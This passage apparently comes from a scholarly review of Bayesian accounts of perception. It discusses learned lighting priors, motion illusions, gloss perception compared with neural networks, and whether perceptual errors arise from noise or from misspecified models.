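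In *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010) later examined what drives the learning. They measured each observer's assumed light direction with 192 judgements, then trained the observers for several hours with the same 30° shift. Eleven observers viewed the discs with one eye and learned the true shape only by touch. Their assumption began to change during the first day and changed further on the second. Another eleven touched the discs and also saw them in stereoscopic depth, so they had two reliable sources of information about shape. They learned much less, with no significant change on the first day.

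The second group probably learned less because they never made a mistake. Stereoscopic depth showed them the true shape immediately, whereas the first group often saw a hollow and then felt a bump. To test this, Adams and colleagues trained ten more observers without touch, showing them stereoscopic depth only when a finger would have touched each disc. These observers learned about as much as the first group, who had used touch. The result is hard to reconcile with ideal Bayesian learning. Anyone who knows a disc's shape and shading can work out where the light is, whether or not they first guessed the shape wrongly, so an ideal learner in the second group should have learned at least as much as one in the first.

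The learning lasted for days, even though the observers spent the time between tests in ordinary surroundings, where the light presumably came mostly from above. Adams and colleagues infer that the observers kept the new assumption for the laboratory and the old one for elsewhere. *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts* also supports the idea that people can hold several assumptions about lighting. In that experiment, observers learned that red light came from roughly overhead while green light came from a direction 10° away.

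### Why a faint pattern seems to move slowly

Motion illusions are a more demanding test because a single model has to explain many of them. When a long straight edge moves behind a small window, only its motion perpendicular to the edge is visible, since sliding along its length doesn't change the view. Each edge of a moving object is therefore consistent with a line of possible velocities. Two edges with different orientations give two lines, and the true velocity is where they cross. People sometimes see this velocity and sometimes see one closer to the average of the two edges' perpendicular motions.

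Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, explained both outcomes with two assumptions: measurements of the image are noisy, and slow motions are more common than fast ones. Both distributions are normal, so the most probable velocity has an exact formula. For motion along one dimension it reduces to

perceived velocity = true velocity × C / (C + r²),

where C measures how strongly brightness varies across the image and r is the ratio of the assumed noise to the assumed spread of velocities. This ratio is the only free parameter. C grows with the square of contrast. If r is 1 and C is 4, people should perceive 80% of the true velocity. At half the contrast, C is 1 and they should perceive 50%. Weiss and colleagues mention a possible practical consequence, which is that drivers tend to speed up in fog.

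The model also explains why a narrow rhombus moving horizontally appears to move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast, while a fat rhombus appears to move horizontally at both. The sides of a narrow rhombus are nearly parallel, so their two lines of possible velocities almost coincide. When the measurements are noisy, a wide range of velocities along these lines fits them nearly equally well, and the prior favoring slow motion shifts the estimate to a slower, diagonal velocity. The lines for a fat rhombus cross at a wide angle, so the prior changes the estimate less.

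Weiss and colleagues showed three people low-contrast rhombuses ranging from thin to fat, with 100 presentations each, and the judged directions closely followed the model. They adjusted r by hand to fit the data, but the qualitative pattern held when they varied r over two orders of magnitude. No value of r makes the model predict more accurate judgments for thin rhombuses than for fat ones. They also compared the model with six sets of published results, including one in which people misjudged a pattern's direction by about 55°. The model reproduced most of the trends in these results but was a poor fit to the data on how perceived speed depends on contrast. Extending it to include the visual system's response to contrast improved that fit.

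### Which illusions are good guesses?

Weiss and colleagues call their observer optimal under reasonable assumptions, and a commentary by Geisler and Kersten in the same journal suggested that human vision may be closer to optimal than people had thought. But a model that predicts human errors does not by itself establish that those errors are the best available compromise, because that depends on how fast things really move.

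Suppose that velocities in the world have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, and that measurements at low contrast have noise with a standard deviation of 10. The best estimate is then half the measured value. If an experimenter repeatedly shows a pattern moving at 10, the observer will on average see it moving at 5. This bias appears only because the experimenter holds the true velocity fixed. In ordinary life the true velocity varies, and on the occasions when the observer sees a velocity of 5, the true velocities average exactly 5. Using the raw measurement as the estimate would remove the bias in the experiment but double the average squared error in ordinary life.

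If the real standard deviation of velocities were 20, the same observer would have a wrong model. When the observer saw 5, the true velocity would average 8, and by the squared-gap formula the average squared error would be 125 instead of the minimum of 80. The observer would behave identically in the laboratory in both worlds, so more precise measurements of illusions cannot show which world the observer is in. That requires measuring real velocities. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct evidence for either their prior or their noise model.

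Researchers have made such measurements in a few cases. One concerns the illusion that a vertical line is longer than a horizontal line of the same length. Kersten and colleagues describe a 2002 study in which Catherine Howe and Dale Purves measured three-dimensional distances in real scenes and compared them with the corresponding distances in the image. The average ratio of the two varied with orientation in the same way as perceived length does. The illusion is therefore plausibly a good guess about real scenes, and an error only when the lines are drawn on flat paper.

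The Kanizsa triangle, in which three discs with wedges cut out of them create the appearance of a sharp-edged triangle, can probably be explained in a similar way. Three such discs are rarely so well aligned by accident, and in most scenes an object in front of them would be the better explanation. *Perception as construction of the world*, however, treats the illusion as inference that goes wrong, since there is only blank paper between the discs. The evidence that an object is usually the better explanation is weaker than the evidence for the vertical line, because it rests on what seems likely rather than on a count of real scenes.

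An error is more likely to reflect a wrong model if the image contains enough information for people to avoid it and they still make it consistently. Researchers can check this with computer-generated images, because they know exactly the scene that produced each one.

### Gloss

In *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) used such images to study how shiny a surface looks. They rendered 10,000 pictures of bumpy surfaces that varied in gloss, colour, depth of relief and lighting. They trained ten neural networks to compress each picture into ten numbers and to predict its pixels, without any information about gloss or light. Ten other networks learned to label the surfaces as glossy or matte from correctly labelled examples.

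The networks trained without labels nevertheless grouped pictures by gloss and lighting. A linear rule applied to the ten numbers they used to represent each picture separated glossy from matte surfaces with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 99.4% for networks trained on the correct labels. Storrs and colleagues then used this rule to predict how glossy new pictures would look to people.

Twenty people rated 50 new surfaces. The true reflectance explained 73% of the variation in their average ratings, networks trained with labels explained 40%, and networks trained without labels explained 84%. In another test, people compared surfaces of identical material whose bumps grew steadily deeper. Deeper bumps usually looked glossier, but in 7 of 20 sequences the gloss seemed greatest at an intermediate depth. In 18 of the 20 sequences, the networks trained without labels correctly predicted which of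 these patterns would occur. The predictions of the networks trained with labels were mostly the opposite of people's judgements. Storrs and colleagues chose sequences on which the two kinds of network disagreed, which made the test hard but also means that the sequences are not a typical sample of surfaces.

Other networks recovered the true gloss almost perfectly from the same kind of image, so ambiguity in the images did not force people's mistakes in these experiments. Storrs and colleagues suggest that human vision learns to summarise images efficiently and only partly separates material from shape and lighting. Deeper bumps make the image of a surface more like that of a glossier one, and people perceive some of this effect of shape as gloss.

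Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026), in *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, found much larger errors with more varied images. They combined 36 shapes with 36 lighting environments and showed each combination from three viewpoints, giving 3,888 pictures. The 295 people in the analysis adjusted a reference object until it looked as glossy as the one in the picture. Their average settings had a correlation of only 0.52 with the true reflectance. But each person's settings typically had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of the others who judged the same pictures, so most of the error was shared and can't be random noise in each person's judgement.

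The true reflectance was again recoverable from the images. The estimates of a deep network trained on several hundred thousand additional images had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true reflectance, but below 0.5 with human judgements. A network with a single filter, which responds to bright spots with dark surroundings and to diagonal streaks, reached 0.65 with human judgements. People seem to rely heavily on highlights, which are a good clue in many scenes. But a glossy object in diffuse light may have none, and Morimoto and colleagues found far more glossy objects that looked matte than matte objects that looked glossy.

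These results do not yet show that human gloss perception is suboptimal in daily life. The deep network specialised in one task and one kind of rendered object, whereas people bring habits formed by moving around real objects with two eyes. Morimoto and colleagues also note that some small groups of shapes or lighting environments gave much higher correlations with the truth, so the figure of 0.52 depends on the choice of pictures. In addition, people had to match how glossy things looked, which is not quite the same as estimating a physical parameter. The experiments do establish that people make systematic errors about reflectance, and that the images do not make these errors unavoidable.

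### What if there is no model in the head?

Many vision scientists doubt that the brain contains beliefs like the ones about lamps and blur described so far. Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024) contrast two views in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*. On the generative view, the brain has a model of how scenes produce images and searches for the scene that best explains the current image. On the discriminative view, the brain transforms images directly into useful answers, as a neural network does when it labels photographs, and any knowledge it has of the world is implicit in that transformation.

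Even if the discriminative view is right and perception uses no generative model, a direct mapping can make exactly the same errors as an observer with a wrong one. Suppose a network learns to estimate reflectance from luminance, and every training example comes from a room with an illumination of 100. It will learn to divide by 100, although nothing in it represents a lamp. In a room with an illumination of 50, it will give white paper a reflectance of 0.4, just like the observer who assumed the wrong illumination. More generally, a sufficiently flexible mapping that minimises squared error over many examples approaches the posterior mean for the process that generated those examples. The training examples take the place of the generative model, and the mapping is misspecified if they differ from the world in which it is used.

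A good match between a person and a Bayesian observer does not show how the brain gets its answers. Peters and colleagues point out that a feedforward network can in principle carry out inference on a generative model to any desired precision. Yuille and Kersten favour a system that generates images internally to test its guesses, but they stress that Bayesian inference does not strictly require one.

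The two kinds of system differ more in how they recover from an error. If told that the lamp has changed, an observer with an explicit model can replace one number and immediately improve every judgement that depends on it. A direct mapping usually needs new examples, and separate mappings for shape and lightness would each need their own. If the brain has one shared representation of the light, training on one task should change performance on the others.

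The evidence is mixed on whether people use a single internal model of the scene across tasks. In the 2004 experiment by Adams and colleagues, training on shape carried over to lightness. *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception*, however, reports that people assumed light from above and somewhat to the left when judging shape, but from almost directly overhead when judging lightness, and that a person's assumption in one task did not predict the other. In *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, training with touch changed the assumed light in a shape judgement but apparently not in a visual search task. These results fit several partly separate assumptions better than a single model. A perceiver with such assumptions may have no coherent generative model to compare with the truth, but its excess loss is still well defined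 because it depends only on the perceiver's answers and the true process.

Peters and colleagues, who include supporters of both approaches, expect the brain to combine them. Yuille and Kersten describe one possible combination, in which fast detectors propose a face in a picture of a tree and a generative model then rejects the proposal because tree bark explains that part of the image better. The networks of Storrs and colleagues are a different kind of hybrid. Their generative model is a model of pixels, and it represents gloss only because gloss is a useful summary of how pixels vary.

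### Measuring the operator

Although we can't directly observe what illumination a person assumes, we can at least partly inspect both the assumed and the true operator of a scientific instrument. A star is so distant that it is practically a point, so a telescope's picture of a star shows how the telescope blurs light. After the Hubble Space Telescope launched in 1990, astronomers discovered from its images of stars that its main mirror had the wrong shape. They used the measured blur to sharpen its pictures by computer until astronauts installed corrective optics in 1993.

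Often scientists know the accurate operator but cannot afford to use it, because each calculation takes too long. Jari Kaipio and Erkki Somersalo developed a way to use a cheap operator B and allow for its errors. The measurement equation can be written as

y = Bx + (A − B)x + noise,

which is still exactly true. The middle term is the approximation error. Before any real measurements arrive, the scientist draws many possible values of x from the prior, applies both operators to each one, and records the mean and covariance of the difference. The analysis then treats the approximation error as extra noise with that mean and covariance. The accurate operator is needed only for this preparation, and the cheap one does the work afterwards.

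For the sensor with a true gain of 1 and an assumed gain of 0.8, suppose that the prior for x has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The approximation error is 0.2x, so its standard deviation is 2. If x is 10 and there is no other noise, treating this error as independent noise gives an estimate of 11.8 with a standard deviation of 2.4. Ignoring the error gives 12.5 with a standard deviation of zero. The first estimate is only slightly better, but the true value is within one standard deviation of it. Treating the error as independent discards some information, because the error grows with x. An analysis that also used this relationship would recover 10 exactly in this case.

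In 2006 Simon Arridge, Kaipio, Somersalo and several colleagues applied the method to optical tomography, which reconstructs the inside of tissue from light that has passed through it. Including the approximation error let them use calculation grids that would otherwise have been too coarse. The method relies on a realistic prior, since the errors are simulated using scenes drawn from it, and on the operator that takes more computation being close to the truth.

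Many newer imaging methods replace the bell-shaped prior with a neural network trained on real images. A better prior can reveal a wrong operator if the operator leads to an impossible image. If the two points of light in the earlier example have brightnesses of 9 and 1, the observer who overestimates the blur gets 12.7 and −3.3, which is impossible because brightness cannot be negative. But if the true brightnesses are 6 and 4, the observer gets 6.74 and 2.74, which might be an ordinary pair of values, so even a flawless prior over images might not reveal the error. Such a prior may make the error harder to spot, because the reconstruction will look realistic.

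The hardest case is when the operator is known to be wrong but there is no more accurate operator to compare it with. Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and Anthony O'Hagan examined this case in a 2014 paper on learning physical parameters from imperfect simulators. They used the example of a simple machine. In the model, the machine's output is proportional to the effort put in, but friction makes the real output fall further short as effort increases. The scientist wants to know how efficient the machine would be without friction.

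Suppose the true output is 0.65x/(1 + x/20) for an effort x, and the scientist fits a straight line θx to data from efforts spread evenly between 0.2 and 4. The best-fitting slope is about 0.57. With sixty measurements and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.0005, so the true efficiency of 0.65 is more than a hundred standard deviations from the estimate. The line also overestimates output beyond the range of the data. At an effort of 6, it predicts 3.4, but the true output is 3.0.

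Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan added a flexible unknown function, called the model discrepancy, to represent the difference between the simulator and reality. This corrected the predictions within the range of the data but did not identify the efficiency. A lower efficiency with a small discrepancy fits the measurements just as well as a higher efficiency with a larger one, and more measurements in the same range don't distinguish between the two. They recovered the true efficiency only when they added realistic prior information about how the simulator was wrong, such as the fact that the discrepancy is zero at zero effort and starts to grow only gradually.

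## Are human perceptual errors due to noise or to a wrong model?

People made many of the same mistakes about gloss, so random noise could not explain most of them. But perceptual judgements of the same stimulus also vary from one occasion to the next, and neuroscientists have usually attributed this variation to noise in the nervous system. In a typical model, noisy neurons pass signals to a decision stage that makes no errors of its own, so the model would perform perfectly without the noise.

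Beck and colleagues argued in 2012 that most of the variation in behavior in complex tasks comes from suboptimal inference. By this they mean fixed approximations in the brain's calculations, such as those that follow from a wrong model. Their simplest example is a politician who takes the plain average of two polls that are not equally reliable.

### How a fixed calculation can make behaviour vary

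In one simulation, Beck and colleagues modeled an observer judging which way a small striped patch is tilted. Each pixel contains a little random noise, which represents noise in the eye's receptors, and the observer decides from a weighted sum of the pixels. They compared the best weights for this patch with weights designed for stripes half as wide. They scaled both sums to have the same average and presented 100 patches with the same tilt. The sum from the wrong weights had a standard deviation 54 times as large.

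All the variation in both totals comes from pixel noise. The wrong weights create none, but they respond only weakly to the actual stripes, so scaling up their response also magnifies the pixel noise.

Another simulation concerns locating an object by sight and sound. Two populations of neurons carry visual and auditory information to an output population, whose neurons fire partly at random. With the right connections, adding output neurons brings the variance of the position estimate close to the lowest value that the inputs allow, because independent errors average out. If the connections give too much weight to the less reliable sense, the variance stays well above that value however many neurons there are. Roughly, for n output neurons and some constant c,

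variance of estimate = unavoidable variance + cost of wrong weights + c/n.

Only the last term shrinks as n grows.

This argument requires the neurons' errors to be independent. The average of 1,000 independent signals, each with variance 1, has a variance of 0.001. If every pair of signals has a correlation of 0.01, the average's variance is 0.011, and adding neurons cannot bring it below 0.01. Beck and colleagues therefore expect suboptimal inference to appear mainly in the correlations between neurons, or in how their average responses change with the stimulus. The variability of single cells should matter little, except perhaps in animals with few neurons, such as insects.

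Their last example has no internal noise. An image of a handwritten digit is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, and rotating the digit moves this point along a curve. Suppose an observer approximates the curves for 2s and 3s by straight lines and assigns each image to the nearer line. A 2 that is rotated far enough may lie closer to the line for 3s, and the observer will then misread it every time, so performance varies only because the rotation varies.

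Beck and colleagues think severe approximations are inevitable for real objects. Nobody can specify every way a car might look, and someone who has never seen a convertible may think that a car must have a roof. They suggest that this could explain why the eye's optics are so poor that Helmholtz said he would have returned such an instrument to the optician. If misinterpreting the image causes far more error than blur does, a better lens would help little. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. The simulations show that suboptimal inference can cause more error than noise does, but not how often this happens, because Beck and colleagues chose the size of each mismatch.

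### What the argument predicts

Some predictions by Beck and colleagues could help distinguish noise from a wrong model as the cause of perceptual errors. In a 2005 experiment, monkeys followed moving dots with their eyes, and errors in their visual estimates explained 92% of the variation in their eye movements. One explanation is that the visual system is noisy and the motor system is not. Beck and colleagues suggest instead that the neurons that analyse motion are suited to natural images and handle dots badly, while an eyeball is easy to control. If so, vision should contribute a smaller share of the variation when the target suits these neurons better, even if the target carries no more information about direction.

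They make a similar prediction for the motion model of Weiss and colleagues. The noise that best fits people's judgements should be much larger for moving dots than for equally informative striped patches. If the noise comes only from inside the nervous system, it should be about the same for both.

A 1996 model of how monkeys judge the direction of moving dots needed extra noise between the visual neurons and the decision. Later work suggested that the monkeys often stop collecting evidence before a trial ends. A third prediction, from Beck and colleagues, is that a model with early stopping won't need the extra noise.

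The human experiments described below are more directly relevant to the general claim that inference, rather than the senses, is the main source of error, and that inference's share of the error grows as tasks become more complex. They did not test the three predictions above.

### What repeating a stimulus can reveal

A person whose perception is deterministic will give the same answer whenever the same stimulus appears, even if the answer is wrong. Researchers can therefore secretly repeat stimuli to learn how much of a person's error is random.

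For estimates of a quantity, let the typical answer to a stimulus be the person's average over many repetitions. The squared-gap formula then gains a term:

average squared error = unavoidable variance + average squared gap between typical and best answers + variance around the typical answer.

A person's average squared error is the sum of an ideal observer's error, the error from fixed mistakes in inference, and the variance of the person's answers to a repeated stimulus. The ideal observer makes the best use of the same stimuli. The variance is half the average squared difference between two answers to the same stimulus. If a person's average squared error is 10, the ideal observer's error is 5, and the variance is 4, then the remaining 1 comes from fixed mistakes in inference.

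When there are only two possible answers, researchers have to work from how often the answers agree. White and Burge (2025), in *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis*, write the internal evidence as V + W, where the stimulus determines V and W is new noise on each presentation. The correlation between the evidence on two presentations is then

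ρ = variance of V / (variance of V + variance of W).

If both quantities follow normal distributions and the two possible answers are equally common, the answers agree with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the repeatable share of the variance. Agreement is 50% if all the variance is random, and about 67% if half of it is repeatable.

White and Burge asked three people which of two small patches from photographs of real scenes was farther away, and showed each pair twice. For the observer whose results they show in detail, ρ averaged about 0.5. The repeatable errors were also very similar across people. But repeatable errors aren't necessarily avoidable, since some patches would mislead an ideal observer too. In an earlier study that White and Burge cite, Benjamin Chin and Johannes Burge compared people with an ideal observer on speed judgements, and attributed almost all of the human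 shortfall to internal noise. This counts against applying the argument of Beck and colleagues to every task, though Beck and colleagues might reply that judging the speed of a small patch is much simpler than recognising an object.

Repeating a stimulus also does not fully separate errors due to noise from errors due to a wrong model. In the simulation with striped patches, the wrong weights magnify noise that changes on every presentation, so the extra variation would look random in a repetition test. A fixed habit can also look random if it depends on something other than the stimulus, such as the previous trial.

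### Which deck did the cards come from?

*Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) describes a task designed so that errors in sensing, inferring and responding would have different effects. People saw a sequence of 2 to 16 "cards", each a tilted striped pattern, at about three per second. They then said which of two decks (three in another version) the cards came from. The two decks favoured opposite diagonal tilts but overlapped so much that a single card was weak evidence. The best strategy is to convert each tilt into evidence for one deck or the other and add up the evidence.

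People did better with longer sequences of cards but stayed well below the best possible accuracy. The variability of their choices around the optimal ones grew almost in proportion to the number of cards. Noise in choosing a response would not produce this growth, because it is added only once per sequence.

Noise in seeing the tilts could produce the variability in people's judgments only if their eyesight were implausibly bad. They would need differences of about 19° to tell tilts apart reliably in the two-deck version and about 23° in the three-deck version, although the patterns were the same. In a second experiment, a tone sometimes signaled that people should judge only the last card, and their threshold on these trials was about 2.4°. Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted a model with all three sources of error to the two-deck task, and in this model inference accounted for 89% of the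 variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second.

In a third experiment, Drugowitsch and colleagues secretly repeated the sequences. Only 33% of the suboptimality was repeatable with two decks, and 37% with three. In the two-deck version, the random part alone removed about 29% of the information in each card. They also shuffled some of the repeated sequences and mirrored the tilts in others, which leaves the total evidence unchanged. These changes made people's answers less consistent, which revealed two fixed biases. People gave too much weight to recent cards and to tilts near vertical or horizontal.

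These results support Beck and colleagues' view that most of the error arises in inference, but they suggest that inference is more often imprecise than systematically wrong. Since independent noise in single neurons should average out, the imprecision probably comes from something that affects many neurons together. Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest that noise may build up while people hold evidence in memory, that the brain may struggle to process cards in rapid succession, or that it may approximate the answer with a few random samples. Their checks found no sign of slowly changing biases, which could also have looked like noise.

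The proportions of error due to noise and to a wrong model may be different in everyday perception. A coloured ring showed people throughout the task which tilts belonged to which deck, so they had little opportunity to use a badly wrong model. The task therefore provides little evidence about the errors people make when their model is badly wrong, as it might be for someone who has never seen a convertible.

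The split does limit what theories of perception can predict. Wyart (2019), in *Leveraging decision consistency to decompose suboptimality in terms of its ultimate predictability*, points out that a better theory could predict only the repeatable errors, because the random ones are inherently unpredictable.

### Separating learning from calculation

People often do badly when the prior has an unusual shape, such as two separate peaks. They may have failed to learn the prior, or learned it but been unable to calculate with it. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert displayed the prior on the screen to tell these explanations apart (*On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*).

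Participants saw a row of a hundred dots, which the researchers described as children standing in a line. One child, chosen at random, had thrown a ball straight ahead but inaccurately, and the participant had to work out which child it was from where the ball landed. The density of the dots was the prior, and a longer throw was less accurate. With a bell-shaped prior, the best estimate moves from the centre of the row towards the ball by the fraction

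prior variance / (prior variance + throw variance).

For a prior with a standard deviation of 0.11 screen widths, this fraction is 0.77 for the short throws and 0.38 for the long ones. People relied more on short throws and on the ball's position when the prior was wide, but not by exactly the right amounts.

After training with bell-shaped priors, the 24 participants split into three groups, which saw bell-shaped priors, other single-peaked priors or mostly two-peaked ones. All three groups were suboptimal to about the same degree. Acerbi and colleagues conclude that complicated priors are mainly hard to learn rather than hard to use. The model that best described the answers combined both kinds of error. In it, participants have slightly wrong beliefs about the accuracy of the throws, their estimates of the prior's shape are noisy, and their posterior varies at random.

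Stengård and van den Berg (2019), in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, found a similar mixture in visual search. Thirty people looked at four tilted ellipses and said whether one of them was a target, which tended to tilt the opposite way from the others. On average, their sensitivity was 18.1% below that of an ideal observer with the same sensory noise. The main source of the total loss depended on viewing time. Faulty computation explained an estimated 92.6% of it when people could look for as long as they liked, but only 27% when the display lasted 67 milliseconds. Sensory noise explained the rest.

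Here "faulty computation" includes wrong beliefs as well as noise. Stengård and van den Berg simulated observers who made random errors in weighing the evidence, overestimated how much tilts vary, overestimated their own sensory noise, or had randomly fluctuating beliefs about that noise. All four faults produced nearly the same distribution of errors, so data from this task could not distinguish them. The researchers suggest also asking people how confident they are, since different faults may affect confidence differently.

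Stengård and van den Berg also compared their visual search task with simpler tasks in which people combine two cues by a weighted average. Noise in the final computation seems unnecessary to explain the results of the simpler tasks. Visual search requires a more complex, nonlinear calculation, so this difference fits the prediction that inference causes more error in complex tasks. But making the tilts more variable did not increase the shortfall, so uncertainty alone doesn't seem to make inference worse.

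### When better precision leaves the error in place

Training gives another way to separate the two explanations, because a person can become more precise without correcting a wrong assumption. People tend to see almost horizontal motion as steeper than it is, and may report 12° when dots move 4° from horizontal. Szpiro, Burlingham and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual learning improves discrimination but does not reduce distortions in appearance*, trained 14 people for three days on such motion and tested seven others without training. After training, the trained groups needed about 34% of the dots to move together to tell which side of horizontal they were moving towards, down from about 48%. But the exaggeration did not shrink, and in some people it grew.

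Szpiro and colleagues explain this with a model in which more neurons represent directions near horizontal, but the stage that interprets their activity does not account for the imbalance. Training makes the neurons' signals more precise and leaves the interpretation unchanged. The result resembles the sensor with the wrong gain, whose estimates clustered more tightly around a wrong value as its noise fell. In the model, people also decide which side of horizontal the motion is on before estimating its direction, and then consider only directions on that side, which adds to the exaggeration. Participants received no feedback, so the experiment does not show that the error cannot be corrected.

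Noise and a wrong model can also occur together when the model omits the noise. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* compares an observer who knows exactly how the evidence arises to observers whose internal model is wrong. It argues that people fail to allow for some of the noise in their own judgements. Someone who does this would be too confident even if they understood the outside world perfectly.

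Recent work on combining sight and sound tries to infer people's sensory noise and prior expectations from data instead of fixing their form in advance. In *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026) had 15 people locate lights and sounds, separately and together, and judge whether a light and a sound came from the same place. Their sensory noise was lowest straight ahead and rose towards the sides before levelling off. Their prior had a narrow peak straight ahead, although the lights in the vision-only task were equally likely to appear anywhere within 20° of the centre. The prior was therefore wrong for that task, though it may suit ordinary life.

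The shapes fitted to tasks with one sense also worked well for tasks with both senses, so they are less likely to be artefacts of a flexible model. But some of the noise increased in those tasks. Liu and colleagues also note that researchers generally assume people's beliefs about their own noise are correct. If those beliefs are wrong, a model with this assumption can misattribute the resulting errors to the prior or to noise.

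### Should researchers ask whether perception is optimal?

Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, reviewed eight classes of suboptimal perceptual decision and found suboptimal decisions in virtually every kind of task. They also reanalysed data from 17 people who each completed four sessions of judging which way a pattern was tilted. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the person significantly favoured one answer. A group can still look close to optimal on average if its members favour different answers.

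These preferences may not be suboptimal. If one tilt produces noisier signals than the other, an optimal observer may appear biased. A person may also mind one kind of mistake more than the other, or give the same answer whenever they are unsure. Rahnev and Denison conclude that general claims about whether people are optimal are meaningless. They want researchers to build models that specify the likelihood, prior, loss and decision rule, and test them on many tasks.

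In *Credo for optimality*, Stocker agrees that the label "optimal" is a poor way to compare models but thinks the assumption of optimality is too useful to abandon. It lets researchers predict behaviour in a new task before collecting data, and Stocker sees no alternative that does this as well. He distinguishes an ideal observer, limited only by the information in the stimulus, from an optimal observer, who also faces internal limits such as a finite number of neurons. Since scientists know little about these internal limits, he thinks it is too early to decide whether perception is optimal.

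The simplest Bayesian model of how people perceive tilt predicts that they will see tilts as closer to common ones than they are, but often the opposite happens. Xue-Xin Wei and Stocker explained this by adding the assumption that the brain uses its limited resources efficiently. This assumption also led to a new law relating the size of a bias to how well people can distinguish nearby stimuli. Other experiments can test the law, so the assumption is less open to the objection that adding a new limit after every failure would make the theory impossible to refute.

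The neuroscientist Romain Brette raised a different objection, that the standard experiments leave out the hardest part of perception. An experimenter decides in advance that there is one patch with one unknown tilt, so the observer only has to estimate a number. In an ordinary scene, the observer must also work out what objects there are, which of their properties matter and how they are related. Brette compares this to Newton's mechanics, which nobody could have derived by statistical inference from the movements of bodies without first inventing concepts such as acceleration.

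A Bayesian model can include uncertainty about structure, as Yuille and Kersten's does when it considers different combinations of letters, bars and fragments. This partly answers the objection, but someone still has to supply the list of possible parts, and a scene may contain something not on it. Good performance in a task with a fixed structure is therefore weak evidence that perception as a whole is close to optimal.

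### Almost any behaviour is optimal under some assumptions

Complete class theorems also give a mathematical reason for caution. A decision rule is dominated if another rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. The theorems, which go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, show that under certain conditions every undominated rule is optimal for some prior or is a limit of such rules. The table illustrates this with the shiny floor, where slowing down has a loss of 1 and walking normally on a wet floor has a loss of 10.

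| Rule | Expected loss on wet floors | Expected loss on dry floors | Believed share of wet floors for which the rule is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never slow down | 10 | 0 | below 5.3% |
| Slow down on shiny floors only | 2.8 | 0.4 | 5.3% to 25% |
| Always slow down | 1 | 1 | above 25% |
| Slow down on matte floors only | 8.2 | 0.6 | none |

The second rule dominates the last, so no prior can make the last rule optimal with this likelihood and loss. But the last rule is optimal for someone who swaps the two rates of shine, believing that 40% of wet floors and 80% of dry ones are shiny. With a 10% prior, this person gives a matte floor a 25% chance of being wet and a shiny one a 5.3% chance.

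We can't infer what a person believes even from an undominated rule. Someone who always slows down may think that half of all floors are wet. Or they may know that 10% are wet but regard a fall as 30 times as bad as slowing down. Slowing down is worthwhile even on matte floors when that ratio is above 28.

In *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) treat this flexibility as an advantage. They propose describing addiction and other psychiatric conditions as correct inference from unusual prior beliefs, and then asking which beliefs a patient has. Two patients may behave alike for different reasons, and measuring only how far each falls short of optimal behavior would not reveal this. But some set of prior beliefs will nearly always fit a patient's behavior, so a good fit is not evidence that the patient's inference is correct.

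Researchers can test the claim if they fix some of the assumptions independently of the behaviour they want to explain. With the cautious walker, they could offer equal prizes for correctly calling a shiny floor wet or dry. Someone who thinks half of all floors are wet will say "wet", while someone who only fears falling will say "dry". Acerbi and colleagues fixed the prior by displaying it, and Drugowitsch and colleagues measured sensory noise separately with the last-card trials.

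Without such constraints, a fitted model can count one kind of error as another. When Stengård and van den Berg allowed any level of sensory noise and any rate of random guessing in their Bayesian models, the estimated shortfall fell from 18.1% to 11.7%. This was mostly because the average fitted guessing rate rose from 3.7% to 13.7%, reaching an unrealistic 50% or more for some people.

Researchers can also test whether people use Bayesian inference or a simpler rule by changing the quality of the evidence unpredictably from trial to trial. Zhou, Acerbi and Ma (2020) call this a key test in *The role of sensory uncertainty in simple contour integration*. A Bayesian observer gives less weight to poor evidence, while many simple rules ignore its quality. When Stengård and van den Berg mixed clear and unclear ellipses in brief displays, an imperfect Bayesian model predicted people's answers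 better than all ten simpler rules they tried. When all the ellipses were equally clear, one of those rules did about as well as the Bayesian model.

The most demanding approach is to derive the predictions from the environment. *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance* (2015) analysed natural signals to predict how an ideal observer would judge speed, then tested those predictions on people without adjusting any parameters. The agreement between the predictions and human performance is therefore harder to attribute to a convenient prior, although only three people took part, two of whom wrote the paper.

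## Why can exact inference not be computed even with the right model?

A computer can quickly work out how an ideal observer would judge two decks of cards or four tilted ellipses, so researchers can measure how far people fall short of that ideal. Many problems outside the laboratory are too large for this, so an observer with exactly the right model may still be unable to compute the posterior.

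### Thirty smells

Beck and colleagues use smell as an example. Each odour stimulates some types of receptor in the nose more than others, and the effects of several odours add up, so the generative model is simple and linear. Yet the time needed to compute the exact posterior grows exponentially with the number of odours that matter. Mammals have about a thousand types of receptor, and people can recognise tens of thousands of odours or more.

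The matrix formula given earlier for linear measurements yields the exact posterior when the unknown quantities and the noise are normally distributed. Exact inference can become infeasible when each odour is instead either present or absent, even if the measurements are still linear. Thirty odours can then combine in 2³⁰ ways, or about 1.07 billion. The numerator of Bayes' rule is easy to compute because it involves only one combination at a time, but the denominator is a sum over all of them. A computer that handles a billion combinations per second would need about one second for 30 odours, 37 years for 60 and 40 trillion years for 100.

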